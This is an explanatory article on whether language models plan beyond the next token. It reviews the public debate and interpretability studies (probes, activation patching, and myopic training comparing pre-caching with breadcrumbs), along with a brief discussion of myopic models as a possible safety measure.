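# Do language models plan beyond the next token? Pre-caching versus breadcrumbs

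## The claim that a language model only predicts the next word

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all write this way. Many people conclude that such a model "only predicts the next word", and quite a few also conclude that it cannot plan, meaning that nothing it computes while writing the start of a sentence relates to how the sentence will end. Since 2023, researchers have been testing the claim that models cannot plan by examining their internal states.

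The phrase has three meanings, and people conflate them. As a claim about output, it means the model produces one token per step. As a claim about training, it means developers adjusted the network only to raise the probability of the token that came next in existing text. As a claim about computation, it means that what the network works out at each step concerns only the token it is about to produce. The output claim is true of almost every chatbot, though BorisTheBrave, in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (May 2026), mentions diffusion models, which do not write in sequence, as a less popular exception. The training claim is true of the first stage of training but of little after it. The computation claim is an empirical question that the other two do not settle.

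### From one token at a time to "it cannot plan"

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made nearly the full argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that developers train a network to predict the next word from only the words to its left. To generate text, the model repeats this prediction, adding each sampled word to the input for the next. LeCun contrasted this with a bilingual person explaining a mathematical idea, who works out the answer in a form largely independent of French or English and only then puts it into words. In his account, a language model has no such stage and will "just spit out one token after the other without planning the answer".

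Set out as steps, the argument is:

1. The model outputs one token at a time.
2. Developers trained it only to predict the next token.
3. Therefore its internal work at each step concerns only the next token.
4. Therefore it cannot plan what it will write.

Training rewards a language model for giving the right token a high probability, but it doesn't determine which calculation the model uses. Evidence is needed to decide what the model computes. Fridman objected that a system with a sophisticated enough model of the world could produce something profound one token at a time. LeCun replied that this assumes the system has such a model. They agreed that the answer depends on what the network contains, but disagreed about what that is.

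BorisTheBrave uses an analogy about driving to argue against inferring from a model's word-by-word output that it doesn't plan. Any car journey consists of single turns, chosen one after another. A spy who wants to pass for an ordinary driver can begin by copying how often people turn left, but real drivers are going somewhere, so convincing turns have to fit a route. BorisTheBrave notes that the analogy is imperfect because the spy can pick a distant city at random and keep the choice private. An ordinary language model can't do this, because chance enters only when the software draws a token. Any plan inside the network therefore has to follow from the text so far.

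### Inside the network

The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector, and the updated vector is called the hidden state of that token position at that layer. One run through all the layers at one position is called a forward pass, and it produces probabilities for the next token.

Apart from the written tokens themselves, attention is the only way information passes from earlier positions to later ones. Within a layer, each position computes a weight for every position before it and takes in information from their hidden states in proportion to those weights. It cannot read from positions after it. So if the network computes something while processing the second word of a sentence and stores the result in the hidden state there, that result is still available at the sixth word. The last layer is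 an exception. Attention in each layer reads the output of the layer below, so the final hidden state at a position is used only to predict the next token.

Basic training, which engineers call pretraining, scores the network on existing text. BorisTheBrave uses the sentence "The cat sat on the mat": the network should predict "cat" from "The", "sat" from "The cat", and so on to the end. The penalty at each position, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true next token. If x₁, x₂, … xₙ are the tokens, the loss at position t is

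Lₜ = −log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

and training lowers the sum L = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ₋₁. To do so it computes a gradient, which gives for each of the network's adjustable numbers how much the total would change if that number moved slightly, and then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the total.

The sum makes a difference to the argument. Take the hidden state h₂ at "cat", in any layer below the last. It affects L₂, the loss on "sat". Through attention it also affects the losses on "on", "the" and "mat". The gradient with respect to h₂ is therefore

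∂L/∂h₂ = ∂L₂/∂h₂ + ∂L₃/∂h₂ + ∂L₄/∂h₂ + ∂L₅/∂h₂

and only the first term concerns the token that comes next after "cat". Each prediction in pretraining is of a next token, yet the training signal can still favour work at one position that pays off several positions later.

Accounts of pretraining emphasize different halves of this. Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, write that a model learns about distant tokens "only insofar as it helps predict the next one", and that this can lead it to exploit local patterns. BorisTheBrave stresses that training tunes the calculation on each token to help predict all the tokens that follow, and expects training to favor structure that helps with many of them when a network's capacity is limited. Both descriptions fit the equation, which shows that training can favor such structure, but not how large the later terms are in a real model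 or whether they point in a different direction from the first. Wu and colleagues (2024) made that question measurable by distinguishing pre-caching, which is work that only later predictions need, from breadcrumbs, which are work for the present prediction that happens to help later ones.

One of the two main tools researchers use to look inside a language model is a probe, a small separate model trained to read information from hidden states, such as the token three places ahead. If the probe succeeds on new text, the information is decodable, but the network may not use it. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) describes the well-known case of a network that had seen only the moves of the board game Othello, but whose hidden states encode the full board with more than 99% accuracy.

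Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by intervening on it, which means changing a hidden state during a run and checking whether the output changes. They may swap in a state from another run, which is called patching, or add a direction to the existing state, which is called steering. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's model Claude answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento", so the representation of the state was helping to produce the answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools.

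### Where the training claim is out of date

Some developers now add multi-token prediction to pretraining. This method trains the network to predict later tokens as well as the next one from its hidden state at a single position. According to Czinczoll and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was the first large frontier model to use it in pretraining, with one extra token. The claim that a language model is trained only to predict the next token is therefore false for such models.

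Czinczoll and colleagues ran their own experiments on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number through a series of equations, models trained only to predict the next token solved 46.4% of problems with new targets. The best multi-token variants solved between 56% and 59%, and they could more often still reach the target after each equation. Later tokens were also easier to recover from the multi-token models with probes, though these models were somewhat worse at predicting the next token. These results partly support the critics, because next-token training alone produced less foresight than the same kind of network is capable of, at least at this small scale. Czinczoll and colleagues also cite Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), who found simple planning tasks that next-token training can fail to teach at all.

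Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, departs further from next-word prediction. The model writes a whole response, a person or a program scores it, and training makes responses like it more or less likely. In the simplest version, the score of the full response multiplies the adjustment to every token in it, so the third word of a proof becomes more or less likely depending on whether the proof was correct. *“Next-token predictor” is the wrong mental model for LLMs* (Downes, 2026) summarises a comparison by the blogger Garrin McGoldrick between two chess programs. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other chooses the move with the best chance of winning, and has learned partly from games it generated itself. Both output one move at a time, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor.

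Reinforcement learning also produced the models that reason in writing. Before answering, they generate long working in which they may list steps, try an approach and abandon it. Each token of this working becomes input for the tokens after it, so a model could follow a written plan even if the computation claim were true of each of its steps. Dubois treats written reasoning as a way of extending a model's planning horizon without changing its architecture. But LeCun, in a 2026 interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, called it "a very, very inefficient way of coercing autoregressive prediction systems" into something close to reasoning. Neither doubts that the written plans exist, but it is still an open question whether a model plans words that it has not yet written down.

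### The public dispute

In *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works* (The Atlantic, 6 June 2025), Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", and inferred that they do not think and will never understand anything. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 for a different reason. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, quotes him as attributing the models' lack of understanding to the absence of "generative world models".

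Kelsey Piper replied to Harper in 2026 in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, arguing mainly that Harper had described only the first stage of training. To illustrate this, she typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an old, weak model that had only been pretrained. It continued with invented political history and never answered. Current chatbots answer, she argues, because developers also trained them to follow instructions and then to produce responses that people approve of. The instruction stage supports her argument less than it seems to, because training on written examples normally uses the same next-token loss on different text. Reinforcement learning, used in the later stage, does change the training objective.

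A reader commented on the article that "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors". The reader thought that later training shifts the predictions, but that nearly all the information comes from the base model. Piper was denying the training claim and the reader was mostly defending the output claim, so both could be right.

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten, argues that the process that shaped a system does not determine how it works internally. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction. Alexander also cites research showing that Claude's prediction of line breaks involves comparing positions along spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space. This is good evidence that the model is more than a crude table of word frequencies, but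 it is no evidence that the model plans ahead, because the line break is itself the next token.

The defenders cite an Anthropic experiment as evidence that models plan ahead. On 27 March 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku had settled on a rhyme before writing the line that led to it. Anthropic inferred that models which output one word at a time "may think on much longer horizons". BorisTheBrave cites the same experiment but draws a narrower conclusion, that "next token prediction" is an accurate name for the mechanics but a poor guide to how the models operate or what they may one day do.

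LeCun has not changed his position. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta, and in December Fortune (2025) described the aim of his new company, AMI Labs, as systems that "plan complex actions rather than simply predicting the next word". He told Gamble that language models cannot search for an answer and "just produce an answer, a token". He makes exceptions for coding and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is close to being the reasoning itself.

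Part of the disagreement is over what "plan" means. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun described a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. For him, planning means searching through such predictions before acting. A language model that settles on a rhyme a line ahead has looked past the next token, but it has planned in LeCun's sense only if it also compared possible endings by their consequences. Dubois, who argues that LeCun mistakes a model's interface for its internal representation, agrees that current language models still can't plan by simulating actions in a model of the world and correcting course as results come in.

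## Reading later words from a single hidden state

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a single hidden state contains information about tokens beyond the next one. If a model's work at each step concerned only the next token, its hidden state might be expected to contain little of this information. The paper used GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. It took the hidden state of one token at one layer and tried to recover, from that state alone, what the model would write two, three and four tokens later.

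### Four ways to read a hidden state

The simplest method is a linear map from the hidden state to the vocabulary. A hidden state in GPT-J is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the map turns it into 50,400 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Another linear map estimates the final layer's hidden state a few positions later, and GPT-J's own output step converts the estimate into token probabilities. Pal and colleagues trained separate maps for every layer and every distance.

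Linear maps can only find information that weighted sums can extract. The other two methods let GPT-J do the decoding, by transplanting the hidden state into a run on an unrelated prompt. Take the text "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New York City":

1. Run the model on this text and save the hidden state of "in" after, say, layer 14.
2. Start a second run on the prompt "Tell me something about".
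3. At layer 14 of the second run, replace the hidden state of "about" with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish. If the model now predicts "New", the saved state carried the next token.
5. Add "New" to the second prompt and continue. In the layers above 14, the position of "New" can read the transplanted state through attention. If the model predicts "York", the state may have carried that token too.

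The second prompt has nothing to do with New York, so we would have no reason to expect either word without the transplant. Pal and colleagues tried four generic prompts of this kind.

A generic prompt may fail to bring out information that the state contains, so the last method learned the prompt as well. It replaced the prompt's words with ten adjustable vectors and left GPT-J's weights unchanged. Training adjusted the vectors to bring the probabilities from the run with the transplant as close as possible to those from the original run.

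### What they recovered

The accuracies below are for each *Future Lens* method at its best layer. A guess counts as correct if it matches GPT-J's top-ranked token.

| Method | Next token | One past the next | Two past | Three past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear map to a later hidden state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Transplant, fixed prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
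| Transplant, learned prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

A bigram baseline, which relies only on how often pairs of tokens occur together, predicted the token after next with 20.1% accuracy. The fixed prompts barely beat it, while the learned prompt was more than twice as accurate. The learned prompt did best at layer 14, halfway up the network, whereas accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer. That fits the architecture, because later positions cannot read the final layer's hidden state.

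Accuracy also depended heavily on how predictable the text was. Where GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, the learned prompt recovered the token after that 26% of the time. Accuracy rose to 57% and 77% in the middle bands and to 95% where the model's confidence exceeded 90%. Accuracy on names of several tokens was slightly lower than average, at 44%, so long names do not explain the result.

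The headline figure of 48% looks better than it is because of two features of the design. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the figure is not a rate for text in general. The transplant tests also appear to supply the tokens before the one being predicted. In the paper's equations, the input to the second run is the prompt followed by the tokens from the original run, and the training objective assumes that "all its previous generation is given correctly". So when the learned prompt is used to predict "City", the input already includes "New York".

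This would explain why the fixed prompts in the table become more accurate with distance, since each step would give them more of the original text. The linear maps receive only the hidden state, and their accuracy falls steadily with distance. Even the 48% figure comes from runs that already contained the next token. The paper's baselines do not include a run with the same prompts and tokens but without the transplanted state, which would show how much that text contributes. The linear maps are the cleaner evidence on distance, though they may miss information that a more flexible method could extract.

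Pal and colleagues tested one model, mostly on English text, and looked no more than four tokens ahead. They used the learned prompt to build a viewer that shows the four tokens decoded from each hidden state. For "Marty McFly from", it shows places such as Australia and Boston at the early layers and "Back to the Future" at the upper layers. Their project page, *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State* (2023), concludes that the model "already knows that it wants to say Back to the Future".

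### What decodability proves

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on the hidden state at 4 could correctly predict the 10 three places later, but the model need not have worked out 10 in advance. The state only needs to encode the 4, because the probe can learn during its own training that 4 goes with 10.

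Ordinary text has many weaker cases. To predict "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model has to represent something about New York, and "York" is then easy to read from the same representation. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) therefore treat pre-caching and breadcrumbs as rival explanations of results like these. They also warn that a probe overestimates what a state contains when the probe itself learns to do the task.

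A model may never use information that its hidden state contains. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work in which probes read unused information, and Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could read upcoming rhymes at a line break even in models that barely used them there.

A transplant is stronger evidence than a probe, since the model's own layers act on the state. But it shows the state's effect in a different prompt, which may differ from its effect in the original run. When GPT-J writes "York" in the original text, it can attend again to "Madison Square Garden" and to "New", so it might write the same word even if the state at "in" held no information about "York". Testing this would require changing that state in the original run and checking whether "York" changed.

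### Whole responses

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead than four tokens. They trained small probes on the hidden states of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the response:

- its length
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
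- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

The probes beat chance on all six properties in models of seven to eight billion parameters, and they kept some of their accuracy on datasets they were not trained on. Dong and colleagues compared model sizes for two of the properties, response length and story animals, and the probes did better on larger models of the same family. When they applied the animal and correctness probes during the response, accuracy fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. The models themselves were poor at estimating how long their answers would be, far worse than the probes.

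Dong and colleagues define successful probing of this kind as "response planning", but they leave open whether the representations influence what the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals. They trained similar probes and took pairs of prompts that had led to different animals. In each pair, they replaced the hidden states of one prompt's last token, at every layer, with those from the other prompt. If the states the probe read had determined the animal, the model should have written the other prompt's animal. Every model did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change.

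The swap left the earlier tokens of the prompt unchanged, so the choice of animal could have depended on information in them. The effect was also larger in Llama-3 8B, the only model both teams tested. Still, the hidden states that probes could use to predict the animal had little effect on which animal the model chose. Hanna and Ameisen add that the sentences leading up to the animal were generic, since "small, curious" could describe a mouse as easily as a fox.

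### How far ahead the future is readable

On ordinary text, probes can predict only a few tokens ahead from a single hidden state. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on models newer than GPT-J and found that accuracy dropped with each additional token ahead. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from overall token frequencies.

The distance depends on the task, however. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes because a probe can add knowledge of its own. They compressed the hidden states of the whole prompt into one of a limited set of codes, A, and did the same for the final hidden state at a later position, B. Then they counted how often the codes occurred together and computed the mutual information

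I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

which is zero when the two are independent and grows as knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

In small models trained on an artificial grammar, this quantity fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In models trained to find a path through a random graph, it stayed high. When the path had two nodes to fill in between start and goal, the prompt's hidden states shared more information with the model's choice of the second node than with its choice of the first. This could be because the model worked backwards from the goal, but the node next to the goal may also be easier to determine. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

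Each graph also contained two correct paths and a decoy. On the short puzzles that an ordinary next-token model solved, the prompt's hidden states had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the correct path the model did not take as with the decoy. On longer puzzles the ratio was only 1.45. This bears on LeCun's stricter sense of planning, because a system has to represent alternatives before it can compare them. But mutual information is correlational, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat it as a direct measure of planning.

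*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a "myopic horizon" in models that reason in writing. The researchers probed hidden states throughout the written reasoning on twelve tasks, using Qwen3-32B and a seven-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. One task, Parity, asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In the smaller model, the probe's probability for the right answer stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, until the model had counted the last digit in its written reasoning, then jumped to 97%.

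A probe can fail even when the information is present, since it could be in a form that the probe cannot extract. On Parity, though, the models also scored close to chance when they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, so there is little reason to think the answer was present from the start.

On easier tasks, which tested common sense and general knowledge, probes could by contrast often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the working. These early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without any working, and Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression of the answer, with no worked-out route to it. When probes predicted the wording of the working, the right token was among their top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally declined after that. The decline came later on tasks such as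 Parity, where the working follows a set pattern.

Xu and colleagues also found that some apparent foresight relies on a shortcut. Their probes did well at predicting the length of the model's working on Parity, but that length grows with the number of digits in the question, which the model has already read. The probes did poorly on a task where the size of the question didn't indicate the length of the working. The same objection could apply to the response lengths in Dong and colleagues' study, since one can often guess an answer's length from the question.

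*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) compared hidden states directly with the text that produced them. The researchers had four open models write 2,000 stories from the instruction "Write a long story". Another model marked 23,355 events and labelled each by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the world around them. The researchers then applied probes to the hidden states at the end of each event to predict the types of later events. In all four models, the probes did better than the base rates for at least four events ahead.

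They then gave text-only predictors the same story up to the same point. These predictors used embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from a passage. The hidden states reliably beat them only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the longer lookahead may therefore reflect what the story so far makes likely. For example, an unresolved quarrel raises the odds of a later change between characters. A better text predictor might also reduce the hidden states' advantage for the next event.

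Jung and colleagues also steered two of the models while they wrote each story, using a direction taken from the probe for changes between characters. In OLMo, the strongest setting raised the share of such events by 26 percentage points, and steering in the reverse direction lowered it by 33. Because the steering lasted for the whole story, this result does not show that the state at the end of one event normally determines the next. Accurate prediction also did not guarantee control. Gemma's hidden states predicted these events about as well as OLMo's, but at high strengths steering in either direction made them rarer, and much of the text degenerated.

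## Pre-caching and breadcrumbs: is the help to later words deliberate?

The later tokens that probes find in a hidden state could be there because of pre-caching or as breadcrumbs, and Wu and colleagues set out to measure the role of each. Pre-cached features are there for later predictions, even if they are irrelevant to the present one, while breadcrumbs are there for the present prediction and happen to help later. (A feature is a piece of information that a hidden state represents, such as whether a word is plural.)

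Suppose a model answers a multiplication question with a sentence that begins "The answer is". Predicting those words requires no arithmetic, so if the model is already multiplying while it writes them, it is pre-caching. In the Madison Square Garden example, the representation of New York is a breadcrumb, because the model needs it to predict "New" anyway.

Wu and colleagues put "deliberately" in quotation marks when they define pre-caching. They mean that training adjusted the network to compute some features because those features help with later predictions. Neither hypothesis is about whether a model has intentions.

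### How training rewards pre-caching

A network uses the same weights, θ, at every position. To see what each position contributes to the gradient, imagine that position i has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. If Lⱼ is the loss at position j, the gradient of the total loss is a sum over pairs of positions:

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂Lⱼ/∂θᵢ, with j ≥ i

The term for the pair (i, j) measures how the loss at position j changes when the calculation at position i changes slightly. Terms with j earlier than i are zero because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

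In "The cat sat on the mat", the term (2, 5) favours any calculation at "cat" that makes "mat" more likely, whether or not it helps predict "sat". Terms like this, where j is later than i, reward pre-caching.

The sentence has five predictions and therefore fifteen terms. Myopic training keeps the five where i and j are equal and removes the other ten. The network still runs as usual, so later positions still read earlier hidden states through attention. But when the software computes the gradient, it treats those earlier states as fixed numbers. The loss on "mat" can change how the network uses the state at "cat", but not how it computes that state.

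Wu and colleagues prove that this procedure arrives at a myopic network, whose weights are the best possible for the present predictions, given what earlier positions have computed. The proof assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that present predictions depend more on the weights at the present position than on those at earlier ones. The loss of a real language model has more than one minimum, so the theorem gives a reason to expect the procedure to work but does not guarantee it.

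They also measured both parts of the gradient over the training of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. The part that myopic training keeps was consistently larger than the part it removes. The gradient for this model therefore came mostly from predicting the immediate next token, though the smaller part can still affect what a network learns.

### The myopia gap and the local myopia bonus

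The myopia gap is the lowest loss any myopic network can reach minus the lowest loss any network can reach. If the gap is large, the task requires pre-caching. Wu and colleagues estimate the gap by training one network normally and one myopically, with the same architecture and data.

A small gap is weak evidence about how much a particular model pre-caches, because an ordinary network may pre-cache heavily on a task where a myopic one would have done just as well. The gap is the difference between how much later predictions worsen without pre-caching and how much present predictions improve when the whole network is devoted to them, and these two effects could both be large and nearly cancel. Because the estimate comes from two training runs, anything that makes myopic training less efficient will also look like pre-caching.

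The local myopia bonus applies to one trained model, with weights θ*. It keeps the model's earlier hidden states as they are and asks how much better the present predictions could be with other weights:

bonus = max over θ of Σᵢ [Lᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ*) − Lᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ)]

The last entry in each bracket is the set of weights at the present position, and the others are the weights at earlier positions. A large bonus means the model's present predictions are less accurate than they could be, as one would expect if it were preparing for later ones. But a model with spare capacity could pre-cache without making its present predictions worse, and its bonus would then be zero. The bonus also doesn't measure how much the preparation helps later.

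### Tasks that need preparation

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should pay. At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. When the switch is 0, the correct output is just xₙ. When it is 1, the correct output is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The sine of the current number is never part of the current output, but any of the next ten outputs may depend on it. A two-layer network can compute one sine at each position in its first layer, store it, and add up ten stored sines in its second. Without the stored sines, the second layer has to read ten raw numbers and compute ten sines at once, which is far harder for a network of the same size.

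The losses below are divided by p. Always answering zero would score 1.26.

| Probability that the sum is needed | Myopic training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |

The ordinary networks nearly solved the task, and the myopic ones did little or no better than answering zero. Probes found the current sine in the ordinary network's hidden state after the first layer, and the ten earlier sines only after the second. The probes are unlikely to have computed the sines themselves, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) are almost uncorrelated and a linear probe cannot compute a sine. Even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the sines are never needed, the network learned to store them.

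Wu and colleagues found a similar result when they trained networks with the GPT-2 small architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. The ordinary network multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, compared with 26% for the myopic one.

They then padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros to make them ten digits long. The zeros are trivial to predict, so any arithmetic a network does at those positions is useful only for later tokens. With the extra padding, the ordinary network's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers rose to 99%, while the myopic network's fell from 39% to 5%, perhaps partly because the longer input made it harder to attend to the right digits.

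### Ordinary text

These tasks show that ordinary training can produce pre-caching, but not how much of it is needed to model language. To find out, Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 networks from scratch on 4.6 million 64-token sequences of web text.

| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic (reads the ordinary network's earlier states) | 3.26 |
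| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary network's loss by 2.05 and the myopic network's by 1.93. The myopic network therefore keeps about 94% of the benefit of context, although training never rewarded it for helping later predictions. The gap of 0.12 means that the ordinary network gives the right token about 13% more probability on average. The local myopia bonus is only 0.02, so the ordinary network gives up very little accuracy on the current prediction.

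On passages from books, the myopic network did slightly better than the ordinary network at the start of a sequence but fell behind as the text grew longer. One would expect this if the ordinary network uses some of its early capacity to prepare for later tokens. The result also suggests that 64 tokens may be too short to show the full value of pre-caching.

Breadcrumbs explain most of the benefit for small models. To test larger ones, Wu and colleagues continued training each of eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, both ways on 10 million sequences. The gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

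This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 comparison because every Pythia run started from an ordinary, fully trained checkpoint, which may already have relied on pre-caching. Any pre-caching left after myopic training could make the measured gap too small, while the disruption of switching training methods could make it too large. The larger models also trained in smaller batches, so the 2.8-billion-parameter model went through eight times as many updates as the 70-million one. The extra updates can't fully explain why the gap grew with model size, since it also grew between 70 and 160 million parameters, where the settings were identical.

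Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested whether preparing for later tokens competes with predicting the next one, though without myopic training. Their network reads each token at one position and predicts the next token at an extra position inserted after it. Later tokens can attend to every reading position but only to recent prediction positions, so the reading positions carry the lasting information. They trained the networks from scratch with contexts of 4,096 tokens. The loss was lower than that of ordinary networks with the same number of parameters, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

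Part of that gain comes from the extra computation. Monea and colleagues also trained a control with the same additional step, but in which one position still did both jobs. The separated network beat this control by 0.019 to 0.021 at every size. The two jobs seem to compete, but only slightly, and the gain from separating them did not grow with model size.

### Circuit sharing

A network may also compute something useless for the next token because it uses the same weights at every position. A calculation learned because it helps at one position can also run at others where it doesn't. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*.

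One of the researchers' toy tasks starts with ten random tokens and continues with tokens chosen from the most frequent ones so far. The network needs a running count only after the random part. It could learn to count during the random part because later predictions depend on those counts, which would be pre-caching. It could also learn to count for the later predictions and, because it uses the same weights throughout, count during the random part too. Probes recovered the running majority least well when the researchers blocked both routes, by training myopically and giving the two parts separate weights. Restoring either route made the majority easier to recover.

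Circuit sharing still occurs under myopic training, so the myopia gap does not include its contribution. A feature that helps only later tokens may therefore come from circuit sharing rather than pre-caching.

Some solutions do depend on pre-caching. In another toy task, the network has to report which token most often followed "A" in a random sequence. A two-layer solution first marks each position that comes after an "A", then collects the tokens at the marked positions. The marks don't help predict the random sequence itself. Myopic networks got the first answer right 76% of the time, compared with at least 99% for ordinary networks.

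Rofin and colleagues used the same distinctions to explain how a network trained on Othello moves learns to represent the board. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed to the representation of squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, while the reward for predicting the next move made no detectable contribution. The result comes from a single training run.

### A larger gap on children's stories

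Rofin and colleagues also trained small four-layer language models on simple children's stories, in sequences of 64 tokens. Over ten random starting points, the average loss was 2.53 for ordinary models and 3.29 for myopic ones. This gap of 0.76 means the ordinary models gave the right token, on average, slightly more than twice the probability that the myopic ones did. The gap is more than six times the one Wu and colleagues found with GPT-2.

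Probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model, so simple syntax did not need pre-caching. In the ordinary models, pre-caching did contribute to a feature that tracked a token's position in the story. Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching, but their evidence is the difference in loss, which measures prediction rather than coherence.

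Model size can't easily explain the larger gap, because the story models were far smaller than GPT-2, which the Pythia results suggest should make the gap smaller. Part of the reason may be that the two teams blocked the gradient at different points. In attention, one set of weights turns an earlier hidden state into a key, which determines how much attention it gets, and another turns it into a value, which is the information it passes on. Wu and colleagues block the gradient before this step, so the key and value weights still learn from later predictions. Rofin and colleagues say they use the same method, but they block the gradient after the keys and values are computed, so those weights learn only from each position's attention to itself.

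A network trained this way has less opportunity to learn to use earlier states, including any breadcrumbs in them, so some of the 0.76 may reflect poor use of those states rather than missing preparation. This is an inference from the two descriptions, since neither team compared both blocks on the same data. The stories and the short training of 1,000 steps could also matter.

Neither team trained a myopic model with more than 2.8 billion parameters. Their results do not show how large the gap would be in a current frontier model, or in one trained with reinforcement learning.

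### Myopic models as a safety measure

Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret. If everything a network computed at a position served to predict the next token, researchers could explain each calculation by that token. In the padding experiment, for example, the myopic network could not use the zeros for unseen arithmetic.

Circuit sharing weakens this guarantee because a myopic network can still run a calculation at positions where it does not help, and later positions can use the result. The method also reduces performance, slightly for GPT-2 on web text but severely for multiplication. If the Pythia trend continues, the reduction would be largest for the most capable models, where the safety benefit would matter most.

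### Pre-caching and readable future tokens

Rofin and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, to test whether pre-caching explains why probes can read later tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into thousands of separate features. For each feature:

1. They found texts where the feature was highly active and removed it from the hidden state at that position, i.
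2. They measured how much this changed the model's probabilities at each later step. Call the change in the prediction of token j dⱼ.
3. They divided the total change in the later predictions by the change in the immediate one:

Q = (dᵢ₊₂ + dᵢ₊₃ + …) / dᵢ₊₁

A high Q means the feature mostly affects later predictions. The highest value, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in code. A feature for the article "An" scored 0.011, so its effect was almost entirely on the next token.

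Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead and checked which features the maps relied on. At every distance, features with a higher Q tended to contribute less. They call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation of why future tokens are readable.

The evidence is limited to a correlation across features and to information that a linear map can extract. Q also describes what a feature does in the finished model, which may differ from the reason training produced it. Still, if pre-caching were the main reason future tokens are readable, the correlation should have been positive.

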